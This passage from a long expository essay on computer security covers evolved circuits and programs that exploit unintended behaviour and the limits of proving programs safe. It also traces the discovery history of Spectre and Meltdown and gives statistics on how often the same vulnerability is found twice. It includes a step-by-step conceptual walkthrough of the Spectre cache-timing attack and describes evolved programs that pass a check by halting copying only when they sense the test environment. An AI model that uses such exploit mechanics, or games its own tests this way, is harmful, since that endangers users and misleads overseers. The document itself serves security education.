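Thompson's explanation for the strangeness is that human designers divide a circuit into parts and limit how the parts affect each other, because otherwise they could not understand it. The search did not depend on understanding the circuit, so it could use whatever the silicon did, even though the manufacturer had meant the cells to act as on-off switches.

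But the circuit worked only within the temperature range, about ten degrees Celsius wide, that the laboratory had gone through during the experiment. When Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, though another 100 rounds of selection restored perfect performance.

Researchers who evolve software have had similar surprises. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them, several involving bugs nobody knew about. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving a control program to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. The programs were applying so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing. His experience contributed to later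 research on using evolutionary search to test software, a method related to fuzzing.

The same year, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by making a move absurdly far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. Much later, a search by researchers in Freiburg found a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert that raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug even after decades of play.

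In one case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The copying rate held steady for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment, but then programs spread that copied faster only some of the time, which gave each a fair chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population.

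We can't infer from these stories how often such surprises happen, because the editors picked them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. Many are about badly chosen goals rather than hidden bugs. The searches also had more guidance than it appears, because each one had a score that rewarded small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold. Someone looking for a flaw in a program often has no better signal than whether it crashed.

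### Why nobody can list everything a program might do

No method can give defenders a complete list of unintended behaviours for every possible program. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any program would ever print a secret. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and prints the secret if, and only if, the checker classifies it as safe. Either answer the checker gave about that program would be wrong. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936.

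Strictly, the argument applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check every one. But even Dullien's toy computer has about 2.1 million bits of memory, so its number of possible states has more than 600,000 digits. Most programs also have no complete written description of what they are meant to do, so there is often nothing to check the states against.

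Experts have not been reliable at judging by intuition whether a flaw can be exploited. Dullien gives three examples: flaws in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache, and random bit flips caused by faulty hardware. In each case, a large share of security specialists and computer scientists were convinced that attackers could not exploit the flaw, but somebody did. In terms of the bank vault, people had thought of these attacks and dismissed them. The mistake is understandable, since they were estimating the power of a computer that nobody had programmed.

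Hardware has the same problem. *Computing with Time* describes weird machines built from the side effects of a modern processor's normal operation, the kind of behaviour that the Spectre attack exploits.

### What a proof can do instead

A chess bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, because bishops move diagonally and every diagonal move ends on a square of the same colour. This reasoning covers all games of any length, even though there are far too many to list.

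Proofs about programs often work the same way. The prover finds a property that holds at the start and shows that no single operation can break it. The length of the proof then depends on how many operations there are and how they interact, not on how many things an attacker might try. Small designs are therefore easier to prove safe, but the choice of design can matter as much as its size. Dullien's linked version needed only 66 lines, not many more than the flat array, but a link could point to any cell in memory.

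Paykin and colleagues give an even smaller example, a program that takes a number and prints it. In the original language the number can't be negative, but the translated version accepts negative numbers, so an attacker can make it print a negative number. The obvious repair, printing nothing if the number is negative, still leaves a weird machine, because the original program always prints something and an attacker can make the repaired one print nothing. If the program prints zero instead, its weird machine is empty and there is provably nothing left to exploit.

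The silent version also shows that unintended behaviour may be harmless. All its weird machine can do is print nothing, which might matter in a fire alarm but not in a calculator.

Even a very powerful weird machine may be unable to reach the outcome an attacker wants. Researchers have often tried to prove that an attack is strong by showing that it can compute anything. Dullien thinks this is the wrong test, as do Paykin and colleagues. FORCEDENTRY's small computer could carry out any calculation, but it ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps one part of a phone's software away from the rest. The attackers needed a separate exploit to get out. Similarly, the flat array can enter weird states after a flip, but none of them leads to the defender's secret.

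In practice, most corrupted states lead to a crash. Dullien (2011), in *Exploitation and state machines*, described exploitation as programming a weird machine, and Bratus and colleagues credit him with observing that a bug makes the number of possible states explode. Attackers can use only the states they can reach reliably with the inputs they control.

Where no proof is available, Dullien advises defenders to prefer protections that detect corrupted memory and stop the program quickly. One of his examples is a "stack cookie", a secret value placed next to important data. The program checks the value before relying on the data, and shuts down if the value has changed. This check works whatever the attacker was planning to do next. Dullien compares a protection that blocks one known technique to banning a single phrase in a programming language. The attacker needs some time to find another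 wording, but can then reuse it against the same target.

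## Spectre: a processor flaw unseen for two decades

A proof that a program is safe usually assumes that the processor runs it as written. In January 2018 researchers announced two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that undermined this assumption on billions of processors. The attacks exploited shortcuts that chip makers had used since the 1990s to make computers faster, and they worked even against programs with no mistakes.

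### How discarded work reveals a secret

A processor is much faster than a computer's main memory. *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017) puts a read from main memory at around 200 ticks of the processor's clock. To avoid most of these waits, the processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small stores on the chip. A read from the nearest cache takes about five ticks. A program can measure that difference, so it can often work out whether something on the same chip has used a piece of data recently.

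Processors also lose time at branches, where the next instruction depends on a condition, such as whether a number is below some limit. Waiting for the limit to arrive from main memory could leave the processor idle for 200 ticks, so it predicts the outcome from how the branch went before and carries on along the predicted path. This is called speculative execution. It saves time when the prediction is right, but after a wrong prediction the processor throws away the results and goes back to the branch. Intel's Skylake chips can have up to 224 instructions in progress at once, according to *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019).

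The main example in *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can leak data. Suppose a program holds a list of 16 harmless values and looks up any item a user asks for, after checking that the item number is within the list. The check should stop the user from reaching a password stored further along in the same memory, where item 5,000 would be if the list were that long.

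1. The attacker makes several valid requests, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker waits until the list's length is no longer in the cache, or pushes it out, and then asks for item 5,000. While the length is on its way from main memory, the processor predicts a pass and reads the first character of the password. Say it is a "K", which computers store as the number 75.
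3. The program's next instruction uses the value it has just read to choose an entry from a second table. The processor fetches entry 75 and so brings it into the cache.
4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the "K" and everything it did with it, but entry 75 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the table's 256 possible entries. Entry 75 comes back much faster than the rest, so the character was a "K".

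Repeating this for each character, Kocher and colleagues read about 10,000 characters a second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet. They also wrote a web page script that read private memory from the browser running it. Chrome's developers had made the browser's clock less precise to prevent timing attacks, but the researchers made their own clock by having a second script count continuously. In another version of the attack, the attacker trains the processor to jump speculatively to a piece of the victim's code that the victim would never have run at that point, in effect programming a weird machine out of work that the processor will discard.

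Meltdown reads the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which ordinary programs may not access. Unlike Spectre, it does not need a wrong prediction. For speed, operating systems used to keep the kernel in every program's memory map and rely on the processor to block access. As *Meltdown* (2018) explains, vulnerable processors could fetch the forbidden value and run further instructions on it before the access error took effect, and those instructions left the same kind of trace in the cache. The kernel's map generally covered all physical memory, so an unprivileged program could read nearly everything on the machine.

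Meltdown was therefore easier to fix. Operating systems could take the kernel out of each program's map, and later chips could check permission sooner. In the Spectre example, the program is allowed to read its own password, and the only safeguard is a check in the program's own code. The processor cannot identify that branch as a security check.

### Correct by definition

Since IBM's System/360 in 1964, manufacturers have specified a processor's instructions and the result each one must produce, but not how long each one takes. Leaving out timing let the same program run on cheap and fast machines, and it let designers keep finding new ways to save time without breaking old software.

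It also meant that a processor could leak secrets and still be correct. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) expresses this mathematically. The official description of a processor defines a set of possible states. A real chip also has caches and a record of past branches, so many of its real states correspond to each official one. The chip counts as correct if it moves through the official states in the right order. Two chips that differ only in whether entry 75 or entry 76 is in the cache are in the same official state, but an attacker with a clock can tell them apart.

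Someone could therefore prove a speculative processor correct without learning anything about Spectre. Jun Sawada and Warren Hunt published such a proof for a model processor in 2002. Their proof could be correct and still miss the leak, which lay outside what they had set out to prove. Dullien's proof for his password device has the same gap.

Engineers had known for decades that timing could reveal secrets. Hill and colleagues recall a 1970s attack on the TENEX operating system, which checked a password guess letter by letter and stopped at the first mistake. Attackers found a way to detect how far the check had got, so they could guess one letter at a time. An eight-letter password has about 209 billion possibilities, but guessing it this way takes at most 208 attempts. The US Defense Department's security criteria of the 1980s also dealt with such leaks. But Hill and colleagues write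 that many computer architects outside the security field considered these leaks, known as side channels, at most a modest concern for private companies.

That judgement had some basis, because the known attacks mostly recovered cryptographic keys by watching code that was handling the keys at the time, and programmers could protect that code. With Spectre, an attacker can make the processor fetch a secret that no program is using. The designers knew that speculative execution made errors, but Kocher and colleagues say that people had assumed these errors had no security implications because the processor undid them.

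The official description would still be incomplete if it included timing. Researchers have also extracted secrets from power consumption, radio emissions, sound and a phone's ambient light sensor. Every useful description of a machine has to leave out most of its physics, and the designers can't know in advance which of the omitted effects someone will learn to measure.

### What earlier researchers had seen

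Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995) complained in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* that evaluators examined hardware protections much less closely than software, and that this was getting harder to justify as chips grew more complex. One pitfall they described was the use of the cache as a hidden timing channel between programs. Hackaday (2018) mentions a paper from the 1990s, probably this one, that warned about fetching information into the cache across privilege boundaries.

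This comes close to the later attacks, but nobody had yet conceived of Spectre itself. The three men had made a sound general complaint, which the industry largely failed to act on. Their paper appeared in May 1995, and Intel's first chip with full speculative execution, the Pentium Pro, went on sale that November.

The response to the cache-timing attacks of the 2000s was a different kind of miss. In 2005 Daniel Bernstein and Colin Percival separately showed that the cache could reveal cryptographic keys. Cryptographers accepted the danger and wrote "constant-time" code, in which secrets never affect which branch the program takes or which memory addresses it reads. But those rules covered only the instructions that a program officially executes. In the terms used for the bank vault, the defenders had accepted one form of the threat and defended well against it.

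Other researchers studied the kernel, which operating systems load at a random address so that attackers can't easily find it. From 2013 onward, several groups showed that a program could work out where the kernel was by timing its own failed attempts to reach it. Fogh and Gruss (2016) presented one such method in *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR* and told their audience that "CPU design is security relevant". These attacks revealed the kernel's location but not its contents.

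Anders Fogh, a German security consultant, began to suspect that the contents might leak too. In March 2017 he proposed the idea to Daniel Gruss and Michael Schwarz at Graz University of Technology in Austria. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, Fogh (2018) says that all three were busy and "super skeptical", so they finished their existing work instead. Some of the best-informed people in the field had thus dismissed the idea, though mildly, and two of them helped to discover Meltdown nine months later.

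Fogh tried the experiment himself that summer and published a negative result on 28 July. He had the processor read a forbidden kernel address that he knew contained the number 4,096, then use the result to choose what to load next. If the real number had reached the second instruction, that instruction would have loaded data 4,096 bytes further along. Instead, it behaved as if the number were zero, and he concluded that Intel's chips probably replaced forbidden data with zeros. On vulnerable chips, the real value does reach the second instruction on some attempts. Fogh later blamed his failure on oversimplifying the experiment.

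This is a clear case of looking and not finding, but the same post reported two findings that should have worried any chip maker. Speculative work left traces in the cache, since a test read took about 71 ticks after the speculative load and 286 without it. The processor also kept executing instructions speculatively after one had violated the barrier between user and kernel. Fogh wrote that he felt he had opened a Pandora's box.

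Few experts were looking for these flaws during the decades when, according to Mcilroy and colleagues, "top minds" overlooked them. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued that chip designers lacked the expertise to find such flaws, while the people who had it were busy with ordinary software bugs (reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, 2018). Fogh did most of his processor research in the evenings because, as he put it, "CPU bugs don't pay the bills". Most of the two decades that Spectre went unnoticed are therefore weaker evidence about the limits of expert imagination than they first appear. The years after 2013 are better evidence, because a small group of specialists was then working very close to the flaw.

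### Four reports in six months

Jann Horn, a 22-year-old researcher at Google's Project Zero, reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017 (Horn, 2018, *Reading privileged memory with a side-channel*). Paul Kocher, an independent researcher who had published the first well-known timing attacks on cryptography in 1996, found Spectre separately. Werner Haas and Thomas Prescher of the German company Cyberus Technology found Meltdown (Fortune, 2018), as did the Graz team in December. According to a *Wired* article quoted by Gruber (2018), Intel told the Graz researchers that they were the fourth to report this kind of attack, and Kocher called it "a crazy coincidence".

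The odds that the timing was pure chance depend on when the attacks became practical. If four teams each find a flaw at a random moment during the 22 years after the Pentium Pro, the chance that all four finds fall within six months of one another is about one in 22,000. But these attacks would have been hard to carry out without a good way to read the cache, and a very effective one appeared around 2014. If we count from the beginning of that year, the chance rises to about one in 140. Fogh thinks the last important groundwork was in place by the end of 2016. If we count only 2017, the chance is about one in three.

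Shared groundwork therefore explains most of the coincidence. Fogh compares research on processors to mapping an uncharted world. Researchers all start from the same published map, so they tend to see the same gaps, and by the end of 2016 Meltdown was "a single blind spot on the map". He also recalls several earlier occasions when he and Gruss independently worked on the same idea. Secrecy contributed too, because if Horn had published in June, nobody else could have discovered the flaws afterwards.

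Public patches gave at least one team a strong hint. On 4 May 2017, Gruss (2017) posted KAISER, a change to the Linux operating system that took the kernel out of each program's memory map. His team in Graz had designed it to hide the kernel's location. As *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) points out, the change also stops Meltdown, which the team did not yet know about. Horn (2017) replied on the mailing list the next day. The patch probably did not lead him to his discovery, since Taipei Times (2018) dates it to April.

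Later that year, programmers from large technology companies began pushing KAISER into Linux with unusual urgency and without always explaining why. Schwarz told a reporter that this looked suspicious, and that a much bigger attack was the only explanation he and his colleagues could think of. They went back to the idea they had set aside in March. The discovery still took real work, but they had good reason to believe there was something to find and a fair idea of where to look. Fogh's post had also been public since July, and Kocher and colleagues cite it in their paper, though it may not have prompted their work. The four reports therefore probably came from fewer than four independent searches, but Horn and Kocher seem to have found Spectre without help from each other.

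### Repairs that covered one pattern

The first announcement described three variants. By October 2018 there were a dozen, according to *Why ‘Correct’ Computers Can Leak Your Information*, and researchers added seven more in November. One variant let a rented virtual machine read data belonging to others on the same server. Another, NetSpectre, worked over a network without running any of the attacker's code on the victim's computer, but it leaked less than one bit a minute, so a 256-bit key would take more than four hours. In *Fallout*, Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019) then reported a leak in the store buffer, which holds data on its way from the processor to memory. Earlier research on attacks of this kind had not explored that part of the processor.

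Mcilroy and colleagues worked on Chrome at Google and spent much of 2018 trying to stop web pages from using Spectre against the browser. They used Octane, a standard speed test, to measure how much several defences slowed JavaScript code.

| Defence | Cost on Octane | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Make the processor wait at every branch | 2.8 times slower | Mispredicted checks |
| Replace jumps that the attacker can redirect | 1.5 times slower | Misdirected jumps |
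| Force every list position into the valid range | 10 percent slower | Checks on list length |
| Blank out data after a wrong prediction | 19 percent slower | Most mispredicted checks |

None of these covered everything. Making the browser's clock less precise did not solve the problem, because an attacker can repeat a tiny delay until the total is long enough for the clock to measure. One variant, in which the processor reads a memory location before an earlier instruction has finished updating it, "defeats everything we could think of". One of Google's engineers also unwittingly removed some working protections while improving the software that translates JavaScript.

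The team concluded that there was no known comprehensive software fix for untrusted code that shares a process (a running program with its own private memory) with secrets. They did not rule out partial software defences, and proved one of their own correct for the first variant within a mathematical model. Without a comprehensive fix, Chrome began putting different websites in different processes, so that a malicious page would have little worth reading. But this separation relies on the hardware, and Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues (2021) note in *SoK* that some Spectre attacks cross process boundaries too.

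The Linux developers' repairs show how easily a threat model can narrow to a known example. They looked for code resembling the example with the list and the length check, and protected that code. Kirzner and Morrison (2021), in *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, found that other code leaked as well. Suppose a program has two blocks of instructions and should run only one of them. The software that translates the program for the processor may let both blocks use the same storage slot, one for a number chosen by the user and the other for a memory address. If the processor mispredicts twice, it runs both blocks and treats the user's number as an address to read. The program contains no list, and nothing the programmer wrote looks dangerous.

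Kirzner and Morrison used this idea against a Linux feature that lets ordinary users load small programs into the kernel. Linux checks each program before running it, but the check covered only the paths a correct execution could follow. Their attack read kernel memory at 6.7 kilobytes a second with 99 percent accuracy. Full protection was available, but it made some kernel operations up to 2.7 times slower.

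Hardware designers also dismissed a warning, this time a specific one. Kocher and colleagues had written in their first paper, the best known on the subject, that hiding speculative reads from the cache would not be enough, because the timing of other operations could still reveal the secret. Several research groups proposed designs of roughly that type anyway, and *Speculative Interference Attacks* showed how to break them.

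The blind spot also persisted in neighbouring fields. In *Penetrating Shields*, Na, Emer and Yan (2023) reviewed 20 defences against memory corruption and found that most new proposals still left side channels out of their threat models. They judged 10 of the 20 likely to be vulnerable to speculative attacks, and demonstrated attacks on the stack cookie and two other defences. Some of these defences, like the stack cookie, depend on a secret value. A wrong guess normally shuts the program down, but an attacker who can test guesses during speculative execution avoids this because the processor discards the failed attempt.

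### Attacks since 2025, and machines that look for them

Chip makers built protections against misdirected jumps into their hardware, but these had gaps. In May 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that Intel's processors updated their branch predictions slightly late. If a program switched into the kernel at the right moment, the processor labelled the program's prediction as the kernel's. The researchers used this flaw to read memory at up to 5.6 kilobytes a second on a fully updated machine. It affected every generation of Intel's mainstream processors since about 2018. The same month, a group in Amsterdam showed that an attacker can sometimes make the kernel's own code create the false predictions, instead of having to plant them. That September, the Zurich group used a virtual machine to read secrets from the software hosting it.

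Defenders fixed these flaws by updating the chips' internal code and operating systems, which usually slowed the machines by a few percent. Researchers have also turned to other shortcuts in processors. In January 2026 a team including Schwarz, now at the CISPA research centre in Germany, described StackWarp, an attack that lets a dishonest server operator tamper with supposedly protected virtual machines on AMD chips by manipulating a feature that speeds up routine bookkeeping. Like the earlier attacks, StackWarp exploits a performance feature that was meant to be invisible to software, though it does not rely on speculative execution.

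Automated tools now find some of these flaws. In 2023 Tavis Ormandy of Google found Zenbleed, a serious leak in AMD processors, by fuzzing, or running huge numbers of generated tests. He ran random programs twice, once normally and once with the processor forced to work through them step by step. He then looked for differences in the results, so he did not have to guess where the fault would be.

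Microsoft's tool Revizor takes this further. Its users write down what a processor is allowed to reveal. Revizor then generates short random programs and runs each one on pairs of inputs that should look identical from outside under those rules. If the traces in the cache differ, the chip has revealed more than the rules allow. Researchers at Microsoft and ETH Zurich used Revizor in work that led to the discovery of a new family of leaks, which AMD disclosed in July 2025. The written rules supply part of what the 1964 style of description left out, but someone still has to choose which traces to measure, and the test will miss leaks through anything else.

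### Few recorded attacks

Nearly nine years after the announcement, there are hardly any publicly confirmed cases of criminals or spies using Spectre or Meltdown. A working Spectre exploit turned up on a malware-sharing site in 2021, but it seems to have come from a commercial kit for testing clients' defences. A sceptic could reasonably say that the chip designers' priorities were about right, since they made computers much faster while introducing a flaw that almost nobody used.

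The lack of reported attacks is hard to interpret, because reading memory this way leaves no entry in ordinary logs. A victim would probably notice only if the stolen password or key turned up elsewhere. The attacks are also awkward to carry out, since the attacker usually has to run code on the victim's machine, adapt the attack to the exact chip, and cope with a lot of noise. A criminal who can already run code there can generally find an ordinary software bug that gives full control, whereas Spectre only lets the attacker read memory. Rapid patching also removed the easiest targets before most criminals could have built a tool.

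If there have been few attacks, the flaw did less harm than people feared in 2018, but the attack was still possible for two decades while experts assumed it was not. The risk also varies greatly between users. A thief has easier ways to steal data from a home computer. A cloud company, however, rents space on one processor to several customers, who may be strangers or rivals, and its business depends on none of them being able to read the others' memory.

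## How often independent searchers find the same flaw

Four teams reported Spectre or Meltdown to Intel within about six months of one another. Security researchers call it rediscovery when two or more parties independently find the same vulnerability. Since the early 2000s, researchers have been counting such cases, most of them much less famous, in software makers' records. The counts give a clue to how much searchers miss. If two people search the same program and their lists of flaws hardly overlap, a third person would probably find more, whereas nearly identical lists may mean there is little left to find.

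### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists use this idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and fish again. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

For software, call the unknown number of flaws N. One searcher finds n1 of them, another finds n2, and m flaws are on both lists. If all flaws are equally easy to find and neither search affects the other, the second searcher should find the same share of the first searcher's flaws as of all the flaws:

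m / n1 ≈ n2 / N

Rearranging this gives the capture-recapture estimate:

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose Ana finds 20 flaws in a payroll program, Ben finds 15, and six are on both lists. Ben found six of Ana's 20, or 30 percent, so his 15 flaws are probably about 30 percent of all the flaws in the program, which would make the total about 50. Together they have found 29 different flaws, or about 58 percent of the total, which leaves about 21 still to be found.

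With numbers this small, luck can change the estimate a lot. If the program really has 50 flaws, Ana and Ben could easily share anywhere from three to nine of them by chance. Three shared flaws would give an estimate of 100, and nine would give 33. If they share none, the formula divides by zero, and they learn only that the total is probably large.

The fraction m / n1 is also useful by itself because it estimates the second searcher's coverage. Most published rediscovery rates are versions of this fraction in which the second searcher is everyone else who reports flaws.

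### How the estimate goes wrong

In practice, some flaws are harder to find than others, and searchers have habits. In each row of this invented table, the program has 100 flaws and each of two searchers finds 24 of them on average.

| Situation | Shared flaws, on average | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws equally easy, searches unrelated | 5.8 | 100 |
| 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones | 13.6 | 42 |
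| Both use a method that can detect only 40 of the flaws | 14.4 | 40 |
| Each concentrates on a different half of the program | 3.2 | 180 |

In the second row, each searcher has an 80 percent chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10 percent chance of finding any hard one, so both lists include many of the same easy flaws. Together the searchers find about 34 flaws and conclude that eight are left, when the real number is 66.

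A shared method causes a similar error. The estimate is exactly right for the 40 flaws that the method can detect, but it leaves out the other 60, which appear on neither list. Adding more searchers who use the same method would make people more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

Searching different areas causes the opposite error. Here each searcher finds 40 percent of the flaws in a different half of the program and 8 percent in the other half, so they rarely find the same flaw and the estimated total is far too high.

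Another problem is that biologists put the marked fish back, but a software maker tries to fix a flaw as soon as somebody reports it. Once it is fixed, people who would have found it later no longer can, which makes the overlap look too small in nearly all the published data.

### Shared credit in Microsoft's bulletins

In 2004 Eric Rescorla argued that hunting for vulnerabilities might do more harm than good. On this view, a program has so many flaws that an attacker is unlikely to find the same one that a well-meaning researcher reports, whereas the published fix reveals it to every attacker. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, checked this against Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

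The bulletins covered 288 flaws and named an outside reporter for 182 of them. When a bulletin named more than one reporter, Ozment looked for their own accounts or wrote to them, to rule out people who had worked together. Fourteen flaws, or 7.7 percent of the 182, passed this check. Two of the 14 had three separate finders. For one of those two, reports reached Microsoft on 6 May, 20 June and 7 July 2004, and the fix came out on 13 July.

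Fourteen cases are too few for a precise rate, but they show that rediscovery isn't negligible. The true rate was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every later reporter, and it usually released a fix within a few months, after which people had little reason to report the flaw. In one case where the fix took much longer, the first report came around April 2002 and the second in August 2004.

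Ozment also suggested that people find the same flaws because they use similar tools, because the part of a program that matters for security may be small, and because when somebody discovers a new kind of flaw or a new place to look, others rush to search there too. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in software that processes image files. Researchers in such a rush may not copy one another, but their searches are still not independent in the sense that the formula requires.

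### A private stock of exploits

A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has not yet released a fix. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a secret collection of 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The collection belonged to a private research group that they call BUSBY. They counted a match when someone outside the group had found the same flaw and made it public, usually through a security fix.

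The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before that happened. A quarter lasted about 18 months or less, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. The average is partly extrapolated, because many of the 127 exploits in this calculation were still secret when the study ended.

Ablon and Bogart also asked what share of the stock outsiders would discover in a given period if the group threw out its dead exploits at the end of each period. The typical figure was 5.76 percent for a year and 0.87 percent for 90 days. Over the whole 14 years it was about 40 percent, but that includes a few flaws that the group published itself, so the outsiders' share is nearer 36 percent.

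The average life of 6.9 years comes from a statistical model with a constant risk of discovery, which works out at about 13.5 percent a year, more than twice the 5.76 percent usually quoted. The quoted rate is probably lower partly because Ablon and Bogart took the median of the yearly figures, so a few years with many discoveries made little difference to it. They also left in the stock some exploits that had stopped working because the maker rewrote the program, and others whose status nobody knew. For the chance that a particular secret flaw becomes public within a year, 13.5 percent is probably the better guide.

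In interviews, exploit developers said that most of their exploits stop working when ordinary software changes happen to remove the flaw, and that rediscovery is less common. They also described the rush that Ozment had noticed. One compared it to children playing soccer, who all follow when one runs toward the ball.

### Browsers, phones and a correction

Schneier (2017) announced another study that July in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) published the corrected version in October as *Taking Stock*. They used software makers' records of reported flaws and counted a rediscovery when two different parties had reported the same flaw. They included only flaws rated high or critical, except for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where they also included medium ones.

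| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Herr and colleagues issued the October correction because the July version had relied on the label "duplicate" in Chrome's bug database. Many of the duplicates were repeat reports from ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic fuzzing system. In other cases, one person had reported the same flaw twice. They checked the labelled flaws by hand, removed these cases, and applied a similar filter to Firefox. Both browsers' rates fell by about three percentage points, with Firefox going from 17.1 to 14 percent. The correction also removed a thought experiment that had applied the rates to an estimate of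 the US National Security Agency's secret stock of flaws.

They still counted a match when ClusterFuzz and an outsider found the same flaw, since attackers can use fuzzers too. That makes sense for judging the risk from attackers but is less suitable for estimating coverage, because two people who fuzz the same program have partly run the same search.

The OpenSSL figure is close to worthless, as Herr and colleagues more or less admit. The two matches in the table don't include Heartbleed, the best-known double discovery in software, because OpenSSL's own list credits only Neel Mehta of Google. Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found this serious OpenSSL flaw within days of each other in 2014. Herr and colleagues also had to distinguish joint work from separate discoveries by whether the list joined two names with "and" or with "&".

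Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues later repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, using 21,453 distinct flaws in Chromium, the project behind Chrome, and 4,804 in Firefox. In the versions the public uses, they found rediscovery rates of 8.6 percent for Chromium and 9.3 percent for Firefox. An earlier study that Herr and colleagues cite put Chrome's rate at 4.6 percent. Estimates for Chrome therefore range from 4.6 to 10.8 percent, depending on which years, versions and severities the researchers included.

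### Why the rates differ

Much of the difference comes from how long a flaw stays open. Chromium's developers took 81 days on average to fix flaws in public versions, but only 12 days in development versions. If every flaw had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of a second report, 1.2 percent would be reported again within 12 days and 7.8 percent within 81 days, even though all were equally easy to find. The actual rates of second reports were 4.3 percent for development versions and 8.6 percent for public ones. The public versions also had more than six times as many outside reporters.

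Open-source projects such as OpenSSL may fix a flaw within a week, leaving almost no time for a second report. In Android and Chrome, over 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within about a month of the first report, but we can't tell how many more would have followed if the flaws had gone unfixed.

BUSBY's flaws stayed open because it told nobody about them, but they could be matched only with flaws that someone else had made public. If a foreign intelligence service found the same flaw and kept it secret, Ablon and Bogart would have counted it as undiscovered by anyone else. Studies based on reports to software makers also miss secret discoveries, since criminals don't file reports. Both kinds of study therefore probably undercount how many people know about a flaw.

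The flaws also differ, because BUSBY's stock contained only those it could turn into working exploits, while the makers' records include many that might never be useful to an attacker. Obscure, valuable flaws could plausibly have fewer finders, but the evidence on severity is mixed. Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its rediscovery rate was 16.9 percent for the most severe flaws and above 25 percent for the next two levels. In Chromium and Firefox, however, Atefi and colleagues found that critical flaws were among the most often rediscovered, perhaps because they earn the largest rewards.

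Herr and colleagues called the gap between their rates and RAND's "striking" and rejected RAND's lower figure. The gap looks smaller if we use the 13.5 percent implied by RAND's average life for a flaw, which is within Herr and colleagues' range of 10.8 to 21.9 percent. This may be a coincidence, because the two studies measured very different things. Still, if a severe flaw stays unfixed for a year, it seems reasonable to put the chance that someone else reports or publishes it in that time at between one in ten and one in five.

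### What a low rate means

Ablon and Bogart point out that a small overlap may mean that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. If two teams each find 100 flaws and five are the same, the formula gives a total of 2,000. If they work just as hard on another program and each find 20, with one the same, the overlap is still 5 percent but the formula gives a total of 400.

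Even the full lists may not be enough to estimate how many flaws a program has. Suppose the first of those teams reads code by hand, looking for flaws it can sell, while the second fuzzes. They could be drawing on two almost separate pools of about 100 flaws each, in which case they would have found nearly all the flaws between them. Two lists of 100 flaws with five in common could therefore come from a program with 200 flaws or from one with 2,000.

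Someone who holds a secret exploit may not care which explanation is true, because either way a rival probably doesn't have it. Ablon and Bogart say that both explanations could support keeping it secret. But the difference matters a great deal to the defender. If a program has 2,000 flaws, fixing one barely hinders an attacker, who can use another, but if it has only a few, each fix removes a significant part of the danger.

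One way to tell the difference is to check whether discoveries become less frequent over time. Ozment tried this on a 1997 version of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take pride in its security. Researchers had found 39 flaws in 30 months. Two of the statistical curves Ozment fitted to these discoveries matched acceptably, giving estimates of about four and about 11 remaining flaws. A later study with more data found that the decline started later and was slower. Ozment also had no measure of how many people were looking for flaws, so a fall in discoveries could mean that searchers had lost interest.

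The browser data are better evidence that some flaws are much harder to find than others. If all flaws were equally hard to find, the chance of a second report would be the same on day 50 as on day 2, as long as the flaw was still open. Atefi and colleagues found that the chance was highest in the first few days and then dropped quickly, though some flaws were rediscovered much later. They concluded that there is a limited pool of easy flaws, while others may stay hidden for a long time. This resembles the second row of the invented table, where the overlap comes mostly from the easy flaws and makes the search look more complete than it is. Atefi and colleagues did not check whether some of the early peak had another cause, such as several people testing the same new code at once.

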